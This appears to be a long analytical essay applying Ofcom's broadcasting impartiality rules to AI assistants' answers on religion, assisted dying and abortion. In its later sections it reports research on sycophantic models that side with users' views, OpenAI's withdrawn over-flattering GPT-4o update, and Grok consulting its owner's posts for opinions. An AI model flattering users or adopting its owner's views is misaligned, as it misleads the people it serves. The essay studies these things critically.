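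The effect on raw scores was tiny. In the first version, the good films averaged 88.4 out of 100 among people who read the excerpts and 90.0 among those who didn't. But when Koehler asked participants in the third version how far the critics had agreed, the two groups' answers differed by about 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap. Some who read the excerpts may have been describing only those two excerpts, which did disagree. Even so, people seem able to read the numbers fairly well and still come away feeling that the question is far from settled.

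Film reviews are partly a matter of taste, so Koehler also gave 402 people statements about economics together with the verdicts of a panel of economists. Roughly nine in ten of the economists had agreed about a carbon tax, for example, while they had split on the minimum wage. People who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists. On the questions where nearly all the economists agreed, these people were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that belief in a consensus fell by about one-third.

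Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, looked for a remedy in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered people's estimate of expert consensus even when a mainstream view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when they afterwards read a statement about the weight of evidence. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also found that telling readers how expert opinion is distributed reduces their uncertainty.

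This result and Koehler's can both be true if stating the consensus undoes only part of the effect of quoting a contrarian. Koehler's participants were affected by the quotations even with the full count in front of them, but he compared them with people who had only the count. Imundo and Rapp compared people who had all heard a contrarian, with and without a statement of the consensus. A speaker who wants listeners to grasp a consensus is safest leaving the fringe quotation out. If there is a reason to include it, the speaker should state the consensus clearly in words.

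The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In survey experiments run just before and after the November 2020 American election, *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* found that falsely balanced reporting made little difference to beliefs about voter fraud. Perhaps most Americans had already made up their minds. If so, false balance does most harm to people who know little about a subject, which for religion would mean people asking about a faith other than their own.

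### False balance without guests

The BBC's environment analyst told Jones that politicians and paid pundits argue far better on air than scientists do. An assistant removes that handicap because it writes both sides itself instead of booking guests, but it can also make the weak case read as smoothly as the strong one. A listener to the potato item might at least have noticed that the campaigner was not a scientist, while a reader gets no such clue from two paragraphs written in the same calm prose.

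Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the common fear that an assistant will slide into false balance when the user sounds doubtful, and found that none of three small open models did. The models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are all far weaker than today's leading assistants. The test used 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. On climate, Llama used the language of scientific consensus about three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. This measure is crude because it relies on counting kinds of wording. A separate judge comparing pairs of answers rated the one to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

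Cheon also found that Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user sounded sceptical. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts more weakly. A persistent user can change the weight an assistant gives each view in the only answer he will see, whereas a hostile caller can't change a broadcaster's programme for everyone else.

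*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports a different pattern. On abortion and LGBT rights, models tended to give a balanced reply rather than a yes or no. On opinion questions more generally, they tended to pick arguments that supported their answer and often ignored the others. A balanced reply on abortion isn't false balance, because no body of evidence settles the moral question. The worry is that models give balanced replies on the controversies their makers anticipated and one-sided answers on the rest, which would probably include a dispute over gurdwara weddings.

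### Where evidence can set the weight

Evidence can test many religious claims. Young-earth creationists believe the earth is several thousand years old, while radiometric dating puts its age at about 4.5 billion years. Someone who asks how old the earth is should get the second figure. Offering both as rival estimates would be false balance. It would also misrepresent religion, because many Christians, Jews and Muslims accept the geologists' figure.

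Claims about healing need finer distinctions. In 2006 the cardiologist Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial with 1,802 heart-bypass patients. Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, 52% of those who received prayers had complications, against 51% of those who didn't. This is strong evidence against the claim that such prayers reduce complications after surgery, but it provides little evidence about whether God hears prayers, and many believers would add that God doesn't take part in trials. In its decision on the *Swindle* film, Ofcom asked for particular caution with medical and other scientific subjects where a programme might lead viewers to change their behaviour to their own harm. The same caution applies when a man asks an assistant whether he can stop chemotherapy because his pastor has prayed over him. The assistant has to give the medical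 answer first and state it clearly.

Claims about God himself are harder to judge because there is no agreed way to weigh the evidence. Believers point to the order of the universe or to religious experience, while atheists point to suffering and to how closely the mind depends on the brain. When the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009, about 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 72% accepted or leaned towards theism. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments best, or perhaps believers are more likely to choose the specialism. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Climatologists also begin with different hopes, but most of them have reached the same conclusion from their measurements.

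So the remedy that worked in the experiments, a weight-of-evidence statement, isn't available here. A Hindu and a Christian would not both accept any such statement on whether the dead are reborn or resurrected, so nobody can show that an answer has given one of their views false balance against the other. An answer can still give either view too much or too little room, but that has to be judged by something other than evidence.

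### Other ways to set the weight

The obvious substitute is to weight religions by their number of believers, which takes no position on who is right and uses figures anyone can check. But popularity is not a reason to believe something, and the result depends on whom one counts. Hindus are under 2% of the population of England and Wales but about 15% of the world's. If an AI maker counted requests instead of people, Islam would come first, based on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT. Each choice favours some faiths, and the maker would have trouble justifying it to those it disadvantaged.

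Equal shares avoid this, since a small faith gets as much room as a large one. The "all sides" answers that the Gospel Coalition described come close to this method. But somebody has to decide what counts as one religion. Christianity could get one share, or three if Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians are counted separately. The same choice arises with Sunni and Shia Muslims. A movement founded last year with forty members would have as good a claim to a share as Buddhism. Koehler suggests that readers may do something similar when they see two opposing comments, sorting opinion into two camps and leaning towards treating the camps as equal.

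An assistant could also weigh a view by its standing within its own tradition, as shown by scriptures, creeds, councils and what most teachers teach. It can say with confidence that the Catholic Church teaches purgatory and that most Protestant churches reject it. This method works much better within a religion than between religions, because it gives no way to weigh Catholicism against Islam. Even within a religion, it tends to favour whoever holds office. A Catholic bishop and the Catholics in his diocese may disagree about contraception, and "what Catholics believe" could mean either view. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution declares that they are not, so an assistant that defers to the established authorities there takes sides in the dispute.

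Relevance to the question is the most promising measure of how much weight a view is due, and it fits Ofcom's definition of "due". But the person asking chooses the question, and a loaded question can exclude views she ought to hear. If she asks "Which Bible verses show that my depression is a punishment?", a list of verses would be relevant but cruel. Relevance is also least helpful with the most open questions. Every tradition is relevant to "What happens when we die?", so relevance gives no way to divide the space among them.

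### Dividing 300 words by the census

Suppose an assistant in England or Wales has 300 words in which to answer that question, and its maker wants a formula. The 2021 census asked people to choose a religion or "no religion". About 6% left the question blank. Here are three ways to divide the words among everyone else:

| Group | Share of population | Words in proportion to numbers | Words by square root | Words in equal shares |
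|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 46.2% | 147 | 103 | 37.5 |
| No religion | 37.2% | 119 | 92 | 37.5 |
| Muslim | 6.5% | 21 | 38 | 37.5 |
| Hindu | 1.7% | 5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Sikh | 0.9% | 3 | 14 | 37.5 |
| Other religions | 0.6% | 1.9 | 12 | 37.5 |
| Buddhist | 0.5% | 1.6 | 11 | 37.5 |
| Jewish | 0.5% | 1.6 | 11 | 37.5 |

The square-root rule is a compromise that narrows the gap between large and small groups, so a group a hundred times the size of another gets ten times the words. The geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946 for countries' votes in a world assembly, arguing that a single voter in a large country is less likely to decide how that country votes. No similar argument applies to sentences about the afterlife, so the only reason to use the rule here is that its results look moderate.

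From the same census, Buddhists get under two words by strict proportion and more than 37 by equal shares. Christians get about three-quarters less space by equal shares than by strict proportion. Muslims get about the same space by square roots as by equal shares, and much less by strict proportion. The equal shares also depend on how the census form groups people. If it had split Christians into Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox, there would be ten groups with 30 words each, and Christianity would get 90.

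The categories also fit the question badly, because the census recorded which religion people named, not what they thought would happen to them when they died. Some people who ticked "Christian" expect no afterlife, while some with no religion expect to see their parents again. Pagans, Jains, spiritualists and many others share the 1.9 words allotted to "Other religions".

"Buddhists generally teach rebirth shaped by past actions, without a permanent soul that passes between lives, until nirvana ends the cycle" is already compressed, and it takes 21 words. Dividing the answer by census share would give Buddhists 1.6 words, enough to say "rebirth", which most readers will wrongly take to mean that a soul moves to a new body. Dividing it by the square root of each group's share would give them 11, which is still too few. A non-religious view, "Death ends a person's experience, because the mind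 depends on the brain", takes 12 words, and census share would give the non-religious 119. They could use the rest to argue for their view, but then the largest groups would get arguments while the smallest wouldn't get an accurate sentence.

None of the three formulas takes into account how many words a view needs. Rule 5.7 does so indirectly, since it forbids misrepresentation as well as requiring due weight. An assistant that includes a view has to give it enough room to describe it accurately, whether the view has 27 million adherents or 270,000. Beyond that minimum, a general answer might reasonably say more about the traditions the person is most likely to meet, and about those whose members disagree most among themselves. It might also leave some traditions out and offer to say more, which is probably better than listing eight with a phrase for each.

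Census figures are still useful as a check. If answers to people in Britain regularly left out the view that death is the end, the 37% who ticked "no religion" would be a good reason to ask why. But the figures can't determine how much weight each view is due, because they give the same division whoever is asking. A woman whose Sikh neighbour has just died might ask what the family believes happens now. A 300-word answer divided in proportion to the census would spend three words on Sikh beliefs, when she needs nearly all 300 to be about them.

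## Over how much output balance is judged

The Code lets a broadcaster balance views across more than one programme. A channel can show a one-sided film on assisted dying if a second film shows the other side and the pair meets certain conditions. An assistant that divides 300 words among the religions is assuming that each answer has to treat every view fairly by itself.

### One programme, a series or a whole service

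A single programme is the simplest unit for judging balance, because everyone who watches to the end hears the same views and Ofcom needs only one recording to check them. Ofcom judged Revelation TV's abortion film this way.

Rule 5.5 also lets a broadcaster achieve due impartiality over "a series of programmes taken as a whole". The Code defines a series more widely than viewers would, as two or more programmes on the same service that cover the same or related issues within an appropriate period and are editorially linked and aimed at a similar audience. A drama about a euthanasia clinic and a studio debate about the drama could form a series. Under Rule 5.6, the broadcaster should normally make the link clear on air.

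Suppose a channel shows a film against assisted dying on Sunday morning, straight after a church service, and a film in favour at eleven on Thursday night. The films are the same length and only days apart, but few people will see both because the two slots draw different audiences. The like-audience condition rules this out by requiring the channel to aim both films at the same audience, though it can't make anyone watch the second one.

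The Code does not define an appropriate period in days. A month between two films on the ethics of organ donation would probably do little harm, while a week could be too long if Parliament votes on the issue in between. Without the on-air signal, someone who has just watched one side may assume that the channel has finished with the subject.

These conditions don't apply to local radio, because Ofcom judges all of a station's programmes together under Rule 5.13. A breakfast presenter could attack the plans for a new mosque every morning if other programmes during the week gave supporters of the plans a reasonable hearing. The station wouldn't have to link the programmes, and it wouldn't matter if the breakfast audience had stopped listening by the time the others aired.

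### The People's Forum case

On 12 February 2024, the news and opinion channel GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered a studio audience's questions about his government's policies and performance. A general election was due within a year. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints, according to Stanley's *A fine old mess* (2026).

In May 2024 Ofcom found breaches of Rules 5.11 and 5.12, the stricter rules on major matters. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes the finding that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" to promote his record. Questions from the public are a form of challenge, but studio audience members can rarely follow up on an evasive answer.

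GB News relied on the linking rule. It argued that it had planned the programme as the first in a series with different party leaders, and said it had been in talks with the office of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. Labour put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation, and the companion programme was never broadcast.

Ofcom did not decide on the penalty until October 2024, after the general election. GB News meanwhile asked the High Court to stop Ofcom from publishing a sanction, and lost. Ofcom's barrister said at that stage that the breach was the channel's twelfth since March 2023, according to Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*. Ofcom fined the channel £100,000, and GB News sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully.

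Mrs Justice Collins Rice dismissed the challenge to the finding of a breach on 4 December 2026 and refused permission to challenge the fine, according to Crane (2026), in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, a notice from the chambers whose barristers acted on both sides. She said that the channel should have made alternative arrangements to comply, that "there was no plan B", and that the result was "a failure to maintain a duly impartial outcome".

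She was judging the outcome, so good intentions could not excuse the programme. Viewers heard only the Prime Minister, though GB News may well have meant to give Labour an equal hour. Stanley doubts that anyone will ever know exactly what the channel was planning.

The channel's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, says Ofcom itself caused the gap by opening its investigation without first seeking the background, which undermined "well-advanced arrangements" with Labour. The complaint has some force, because permission to balance one programme with another is of little use if the regulator steps in before the second is due. But GB News had made its compliance depend on Labour, which could have pulled out for any reason. The channel could have protected itself by having a presenter press Sunak with his opponents' arguments, or by booking a discussion with those opponents for later that week.

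According to Frangopoulos, Ofcom and the court both accepted that the format can comply in principle, and it will return in 2027. As of 5 December 2026, GB News was considering an appeal but had not announced one.

### How the BBC's online rules define a unit

Until recently, Ofcom could give only a non-binding opinion on whether the BBC's websites had followed the BBC's own guidelines. The government extended Ofcom's powers in December 2025, and in July 2026 Ofcom consulted on a binding code for the BBC's online material. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) completed the consultation on 19 November. Ofcom had planned to issue the final code at the same time.

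Because a website has no programmes, the July draft of Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) uses the term "online item" instead. An online item is anything the BBC presents as a single, identifiable piece, such as an article with an embedded video. It can change over time and still be the same item. The equivalent of a series of programmes is "a series of editorially linked online items taken as a whole".

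The draft also adds to the definition of due impartiality. It says the BBC need not divide "time or focus" equally, whereas the Broadcasting Code mentions only time. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) explains that structure, layout and prominence can create emphasis online, and that the standard does not require equal word counts or screen space. "Focus" suits an assistant's answers better than "time" because it can cover things a word count would miss, such as which religion comes first, which one gets a heading and which one gets the caveat.

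Under the draft, Ofcom would look for signs that two items belong to a series, such as cross-references or one item responding to the other. A shared subject alone would not make them a series. Ofcom would also expect the BBC to publish them close enough together for the connection to stay clear. Links under a heading such as "related articles" are unlikely to be enough. That seems right, since readers can't tell from a general navigation link that one article supplies what the other left out.

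Ofcom left the like-audience condition out of the draft, reasoning that it suits single channels, whereas people reach online material by many routes and are harder to identify. Yet in the same draft, Ofcom tells the BBC to take account of the "personalised and interactive nature" of online use, and a like-audience condition would help most when content is personalised. Suppose a BBC app recommended an article against assisted dying to people who read about churches, and one in favour to everybody else. If the BBC had clearly linked the two articles, they might well count as a balanced series, even though many readers wouldn't click through to the other side.

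### Answers, conversations, histories and populations

An AI developer that wanted to borrow these rules would first have to decide how much of an assistant's output to judge for balance. The smallest unit is a single answer. Judging each answer separately works well for a question like "Should doctors be allowed to help dying patients end their lives?", because the person may read the reply and leave. It works badly for follow-ups, because someone who then asks what safeguards supporters propose doesn't need to hear the opponents' whole case again.

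A conversation is probably the closest equivalent to a programme, because the same person sees all of it. It also resembles a live news page, which is continually updated and which Ofcom would ordinarily treat as one item. But a producer who schedules a bishop and then a humanist knows that both will appear, whereas an assistant never knows whether the user will send another message. If it gives the case for assisted dying now and saves the case against for later, it is relying on the user to continue the conversation, much as GB News relied on Labour.

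Many answers from AI assistants end with an offer to set out the other side. The offer is useful because it shows that there is another side, but the assistant sets it out only if the user accepts, whereas a linked programme is broadcast whoever is watching. On a major matter, it is safer to include the main opposing arguments in the first answer, even if briefly, and go into detail later on whatever the person asks about.

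Assistants can also carry information from one conversation to the next, so a maker could judge balance over a user's whole history. But someone who read the case for assisted dying in March may have forgotten most of it by September, and would be puzzled if a new conversation opened with the arguments they had missed. The assistant would also have to keep a record of which religious and moral arguments each person had heard. People may reasonably not want such a record, and UK data protection law gives special protection to information about religious belief.

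The largest unit is all answers to all users, which corresponds to a local station's whole service. It appeals to makers because they can take a large sample of answers, add up the arguments on each side and publish a single figure. But no user sees all those answers. Using this unit would also reverse the logic of the radio rules by applying the loosest test to the speakers with the largest audiences.

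### Balanced in total, one-sided for every user

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether the law should allow assisted dying. Half have told it they support legalisation, and half have told it they oppose it. Each answer contains ten sentences of argument. Each answer's lean is the number of sentences in favour minus the number against, divided by ten, so it runs from +1 (entirely in favour) to −1 (entirely against).

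| How the assistant answers | Supporters read (for, against) | Opponents read (for, against) | Total (for, against) | Average lean | Average size of lean, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same balance for everyone | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5,000, 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilts towards the user | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 5,000, 5,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gives only the user's side | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5,000, 5,000 | 0 | 1 |

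All three assistants have the same totals and an average lean of zero, so a maker that looked only at those columns couldn't tell them apart. Yet every user of the third assistant reads ten sentences for one side and none for the other. The last column shows the difference because it averages how far each person's answer leans, regardless of direction, so opposite leans don't cancel out.

Correcting the total can still leave some users with one-sided answers. Suppose 625 of the 1,000 users are supporters and 375 are opponents, and the assistant gives each user ten sentences, all for their own side. The total is then 6,250 sentences in favour and 3,750 against. To correct this, the maker gives each supporter eight sentences in favour and two against, and leaves the opponents' answers as they were. The total is now exactly 5,000 on each side. The opponents still read nothing in favour, and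 the maker has no reason to change their answers because the total is already balanced.

A broadcaster could defend totals like these only by treating the supporters' answers and the opponents' answers as a linked series. The answers share a subject and could even go out in the same minute, but the assistant aims each version at people who already agree with it, so the two audiences differ. The like-audience condition would forbid this, as it would the Sunday and Thursday films. The signalling rule would also be a problem, because nobody has told the supporters that another version exists, and they couldn't read it in a stranger's private conversation.

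The July draft would rely on signalling and editorial linkage for this, without the like-audience condition. But Ofcom's worry about identifying online audiences hardly applies to an assistant, which may know a good deal about the person reading each answer. A developer that copied the online rules would do well to restore the like-audience condition.

Balance is still worth checking across many answers. One side has to come first in each answer, so no user has grounds to object if the case for assisted dying comes first in hers. But if it comes first in 900 answers out of 1,000, the assistant has a slant that can be seen only across the whole set. The same is true of small habits of wording, such as usually writing that one side "argues" and the other "claims".

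### What assistants do when they know who is asking

The example matters mainly if assistants act on what they know about people. *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, a working paper by Khan, Umer and colleagues dated July 2026, tested how assistants use a person's religion. The researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok produce financial advice in simulated exchanges between an adviser and a client. The adviser and client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, which makes 16 pairings. The client was considering whether to invest in global stocks, buy a house or buy life insurance. There were 432 exchanges, which works out at three for each combination of model, pairing and decision.

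Only 12% to 18% of the answers counted as unbiased, depending on the model and the decision. Gemini showed more bias than Grok, and ChatGPT showed about as much as Grok. When adviser and client had the same faith, the advice almost always included explicit religious framing. Advice on life insurance used stronger religious language than advice on stocks, perhaps because life insurance involves death and family duty.

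These figures may be less serious than they sound. The prompts disclosed the religion of both people, and a model could reasonably treat that as a sign that religion mattered. "Bias" here means the framing of the advice, such as its tone and moral language. Khan and colleagues did not study whether the recommendations themselves changed, or whether clients would be better or worse off. A Muslim client might be glad to hear how a mortgage fits with Islam's prohibition of interest. Choosing life insurance is also not a matter of controversy, so the Code's impartiality rules would not apply to it.

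The result for non-religious clients is harder to excuse. They often received advice framed in terms of the adviser's faith, which they had given no sign of sharing. In those cases the models seem to have used whatever religion was in the prompt rather than flattering the client.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for an assistant's tendency to agree with its user. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote questions that began with a short biography of an invented user, including the user's opinions. On questions about philosophy, the largest models they tested chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but a later study suggests why sycophancy might persist. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined human ratings of the kind makers use in training and found that people were more likely to prefer a response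 if it matched the user's views. A maker that rewards what people prefer will therefore unintentionally reward some agreement.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than human respondents did. People also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. The study concerned users' conduct, often in quarrels with other people, so it is weaker evidence about religious doctrine or public policy. But it suggests that users won't complain about answers that lean their way.

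Cheon found that a small model stressed the climate consensus more to sceptics, which points the other way, at least on settled science. Perhaps training makes a model keep to the answer where there is a well-known right one. Assisted dying has no such answer, so the user's opinion may count for more. This is a guess, which could be tested by putting both kinds of question to the same models.

A paired-prompt test could miss an assistant that sides with whoever is asking. If it argues warmly for assisted dying when a supporter asks, and just as warmly against it when an opponent asks, it has treated the two sides alike. To catch this, a tester would have to keep the question the same and change only the person asking, for example from a Catholic nurse to a humanist whose father is dying. The tone and examples might properly differ, but both answers should explain the main arguments on each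 side.

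## Who may voice an opinion

A channel's owner who says on air that Parliament was right to legalise abortion has broken the Code. A presenter may say the same, as long as she isn't presenting the news and the channel adequately represents other views. A guest may say it freely, and the broadcaster must make sure that viewers hear the other side.

### Owners, presenters and guests

Rule 5.4 requires broadcasters to exclude the opinions of "the person providing the service" on matters of controversy. Ofcom takes this to mean the licensee, the company's officers and anyone with editorial responsibility, but not ordinarily a presenter. An owner who says he is speaking only for himself still breaks the rule. The rule exempts speeches in a legislature or a court, and opinions about the provision of programme services.

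The rule applies to popular causes too. In July 2023 *The Live Desk* on GB News promoted the channel's own campaign to protect the use of cash, which probably bothered few viewers. The channel was using its airtime to press the government for a policy, and Ofcom found a breach. An owner already chooses the presenters, guests and subjects, mostly out of the audience's sight. If owners could also campaign on air, they could devote a whole service to one cause, as a newspaper's owner can.

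Presenters have more freedom under Rule 5.9, which allows them to give their own views on controversial matters outside the news, provided the programme, or a series taken as a whole, adequately represents alternatives. A presenter who takes calls must encourage other views and not exclude them. She also may not bring in an opposing view only to dismiss it and return to her own.

The rule also bars regular presenters from exploiting "the advantage of regular appearances" to push their own opinions so far that the output is no longer duly impartial. Unlike a guest who speaks for a few minutes, a regular presenter asks the questions, often has the last word, and returns the next day, so some of the audience may come to think of her as a friend.

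A case now before the High Court concerns how much this last clause requires. Good Law Project, a campaign group, had complained to Ofcom about programmes on transgender issues on the channel Talk. In one, on 29 June 2025, the presenter Alex Phillips discussed NHS breastfeeding workshops for groups including trans women, and called the use of drugs to produce milk "ghoulish and gross". Ofcom accepted that she had promoted her views strongly, but decided that the audience had still had adequate exposure to other views. Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) argues that Ofcom should also have considered how she treated the opposing view and how prominent her own was across her programmes on the subject. Ofcom answered that views need not have equal prominence.

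According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), a judge has allowed this argument and two others to go to a full hearing. The wording of the rule gives the group some support, because the clause begins with "Additionally" and so presumably requires more than adequate representation of other views.

Rule 5.8 requires broadcasters to tell the audience about any personal interest of a reporter or presenter that would call the programme's impartiality into question. A presenter who sits on the board of a hospice charity might have to say so before a debate on assisted dying, though Ofcom doesn't expect presenters to reveal private medical matters.

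Under Rule 5.10, a broadcaster must tell the audience clearly at the start that a programme presents a personal view. These programmes range from a campaigner's polemic to a scholar's considered argument. Ofcom says many viewers are comfortable adjusting their expectations once they know what they are watching. But this signal is a minimum requirement and does not replace the duty to represent other views. Hosts of personality phone-ins on radio are exempt unless it is unclear that they are giving personal views.

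### Politicians and the news

The strictest limit on who may speak applies to the news. Under Rule 5.3, no politician may be a newsreader, interviewer or reporter in a news programme unless there is an exceptional editorial reason, and then the broadcaster must make the politician's allegiance clear. Ofcom reasons in *Politicians presenting news* (2025) that audiences see politicians as having an interest in promoting a partial view. In Ipsos research for Ofcom, nearly all participants were instinctively against politicians presenting news, but they were divided over whether politicians should also be kept out of current affairs.

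Jacob Rees-Mogg was a sitting MP when he hosted *State of the Nation*, a discussion programme on GB News. On 9 May 2023 he read out a short report of the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump. On 13 June he interviewed a correspondent live about the killings in Nottingham that day. Ofcom decided that he had acted as a newsreader in breach of Rule 5.3, and that having a politician deliver the news also broke Rule 5.1, the general duty of impartiality in news.

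The High Court quashed both decisions on 28 February 2025. BBC News' *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows* reported that Ofcom had never lost such a case before. Mrs Justice Collins Rice, who later ruled against the channel over the *People's Forum*, held that a programme can't be a news programme and a current affairs programme at once. Everyone agreed that Rees-Mogg could present current affairs. Press Gazette quotes her asking how a programme could be both news and current affairs "if he could present one but not the other".

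Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules* that the judge also rejected Ofcom's reading of Rule 5.1. The fact that a politician had read the news was relevant to whether it was impartial but could not settle the matter alone, so Ofcom had to look at the full context. So a news item inside a discussion programme still has to be impartial, but the ban on politicians doesn't apply to it.

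Ofcom first proposed extending the ban to news in any type of programme. Broadcasters objected that this could in effect stop politicians from presenting anything, and in October 2025 Ofcom kept the rule as it was and changed its guidance instead (Ofcom, 2025). An exceptional reason now means circumstances that the broadcaster could neither control nor foresee. *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news* (Antoniou, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a security lockdown that leaves a visiting MP as the only person in the studio.

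The argument continues. In *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026), Chris Banatvala, who wrote the Code, says Ofcom's distinction between news and current affairs is false. Ministers said they were considering what to do about MPs who work as presenters.

### One voice doing three jobs

All these rules assume that the owner, the presenter and the guest are different people, or at least that the audience can tell which of them is talking. An AI assistant has only one voice, so it can report a view or assert one, but it can't bring in a guest who holds it.

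If an assistant says that abortion is wrong, the opinion came from training that its maker designed and paid for, even if nobody at the company chose it or agrees with it. Under Rule 5.4, Ofcom asks what the provider's views could reasonably be held to be, and many users would take the assistant's answer as a fair indication of its maker's views.

One assistant came close to reading out its owner's views. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts when they asked its opinion on abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop this. Ofcom would soon question a British channel whose presenter checked the proprietor's posts before every answer.

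An assistant also has the advantages of a regular presenter. It is available every day, it remembers earlier conversations if the user allows it, and it has the last word in every exchange unless the user writes again. But it has no guest. When an assistant sets out a bishop's case against abortion, it chooses the bishop's arguments and tone, and no bishop is there to say he would have put it differently. Quoting a real bishop's writing is probably the nearest substitute for having one present.

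The news rules also rely on different people giving opinions and reporting the news. A channel can have a campaigner argue against abortion at eight o'clock and a newsreader report the vote in Parliament at nine. But a user can ask an assistant for its opinion and the result of the vote in the same message. After the February 2025 ruling, a court would consider whether the report was impartial in its full context, which would include the opinion the assistant gave earlier in its reply.

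Declaring an interest is easier to apply to AI assistants. If a user asks whether it is wrong to turn to a chatbot instead of a priest for spiritual guidance, the assistant ought to mention that the company that built it has a financial interest in people choosing the chatbot.

### "Is abortion wrong?" answered in four ways

Since an assistant has only one voice, the reader has to work out whose view she is getting from how the sentences are written. Here is the same question answered in four forms:

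| Form | Example | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | "People disagree, mainly about whether a foetus has the same right to life as a child, and about how far a woman's right over her own body extends." | Nobody's in particular |
| Attributed | "The Catholic Church teaches that direct abortion is always gravely wrong. Rabbinic law generally requires it if the woman's life is in danger." | The named tradition's |
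| Role-played, after a request to answer as a priest | "Yes. Life begins at conception, and it isn't ours to take." | The character's |
| Asserted | "No, not in early pregnancy, because a foetus can't yet feel or want anything." | The assistant's |

A slant is hard to spot in an answer that only reports other people's views, because nobody presents the view as their own. This kind of answer looks the safest, but its wording and order can still favour a side. "Foetus" and "unborn child" each please one side, and so does the choice of which disagreement to put first. Presenters know they can pass off their own opinion as someone else's by opening with "some people would say", and language models are trained on plenty of examples of this.

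Readers can check who said what, but that doesn't settle whose opinions an answer should include. An answer that quotes three religious bodies opposed to abortion and no humanist would be lopsided even if every sentence were accurate.

A user who asks an assistant to play a character knows from the start that she is getting a performance, which meets the minimum in Rule 5.10. But if the character is a priest, she may ask him ten messages later, "Would God forgive me?", and it may be hard to tell whether she is still playing. Ofcom warns that an opening signal may not be enough, and that applies here. The assistant should probably step out of the role, at least long enough to ask whether she is still playing.

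A broadcast presenter could take a side on a contested question, so long as viewers also got an adequate account of the other side. An assistant could do the same by stating its opinion and then giving the best case against it. But it would then be writing its opponents' case just after telling the reader that those opponents are wrong. A human presenter who did that every day, with no guests, would risk breaching Rule 5.9.

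### What the makers' own rules allow

The companies differ on whether an assistant may make such assertions. In the February 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed the assistant to "Assume an objective point of view" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). It also instructed the assistant to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The first instruction is a default, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users or developers override such defaults. ChatGPT should therefore describe the debate when someone simply asks what it thinks about abortion, but make the case against abortion when asked for it.

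OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the earlier default is probably still a fair guide.

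The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude likens the assistant to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on both sides of deep disagreements. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on heated issues. If a user asks directly, it may politely decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies only to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Under the constitution, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not count as endorsing it.

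In the 2024 version of its Gemini app overview, Google says Gemini should reflect a wide range of viewpoints on subjective questions, which it defines as those that neither primary sources nor expert consensus can settle. Google treats any opinion Gemini appears to express as a by-product of training on human writing, and says it adjusts the model towards objective answers.

xAI has published Grok's standing instructions since May 2025. After the episode with Musk's posts, it told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned perspective. These instructions were about opinions in general, with no separate rule for religion.

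Of the four companies, xAI gives its assistant the most room to voice an opinion. OpenAI and Google direct theirs towards describing the debate, and Anthropic lets its assistant keep its view to itself. Google and Anthropic also differ on whether the assistant has a view to disclose, which may matter more. If an apparent opinion is only a by-product, as Google suggests, there is nothing to disclose. But when an assistant admits to having a view and withholds it, as Anthropic allows, the admission helps the user judge how to read the rest of the answer.

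### The argument for reticence

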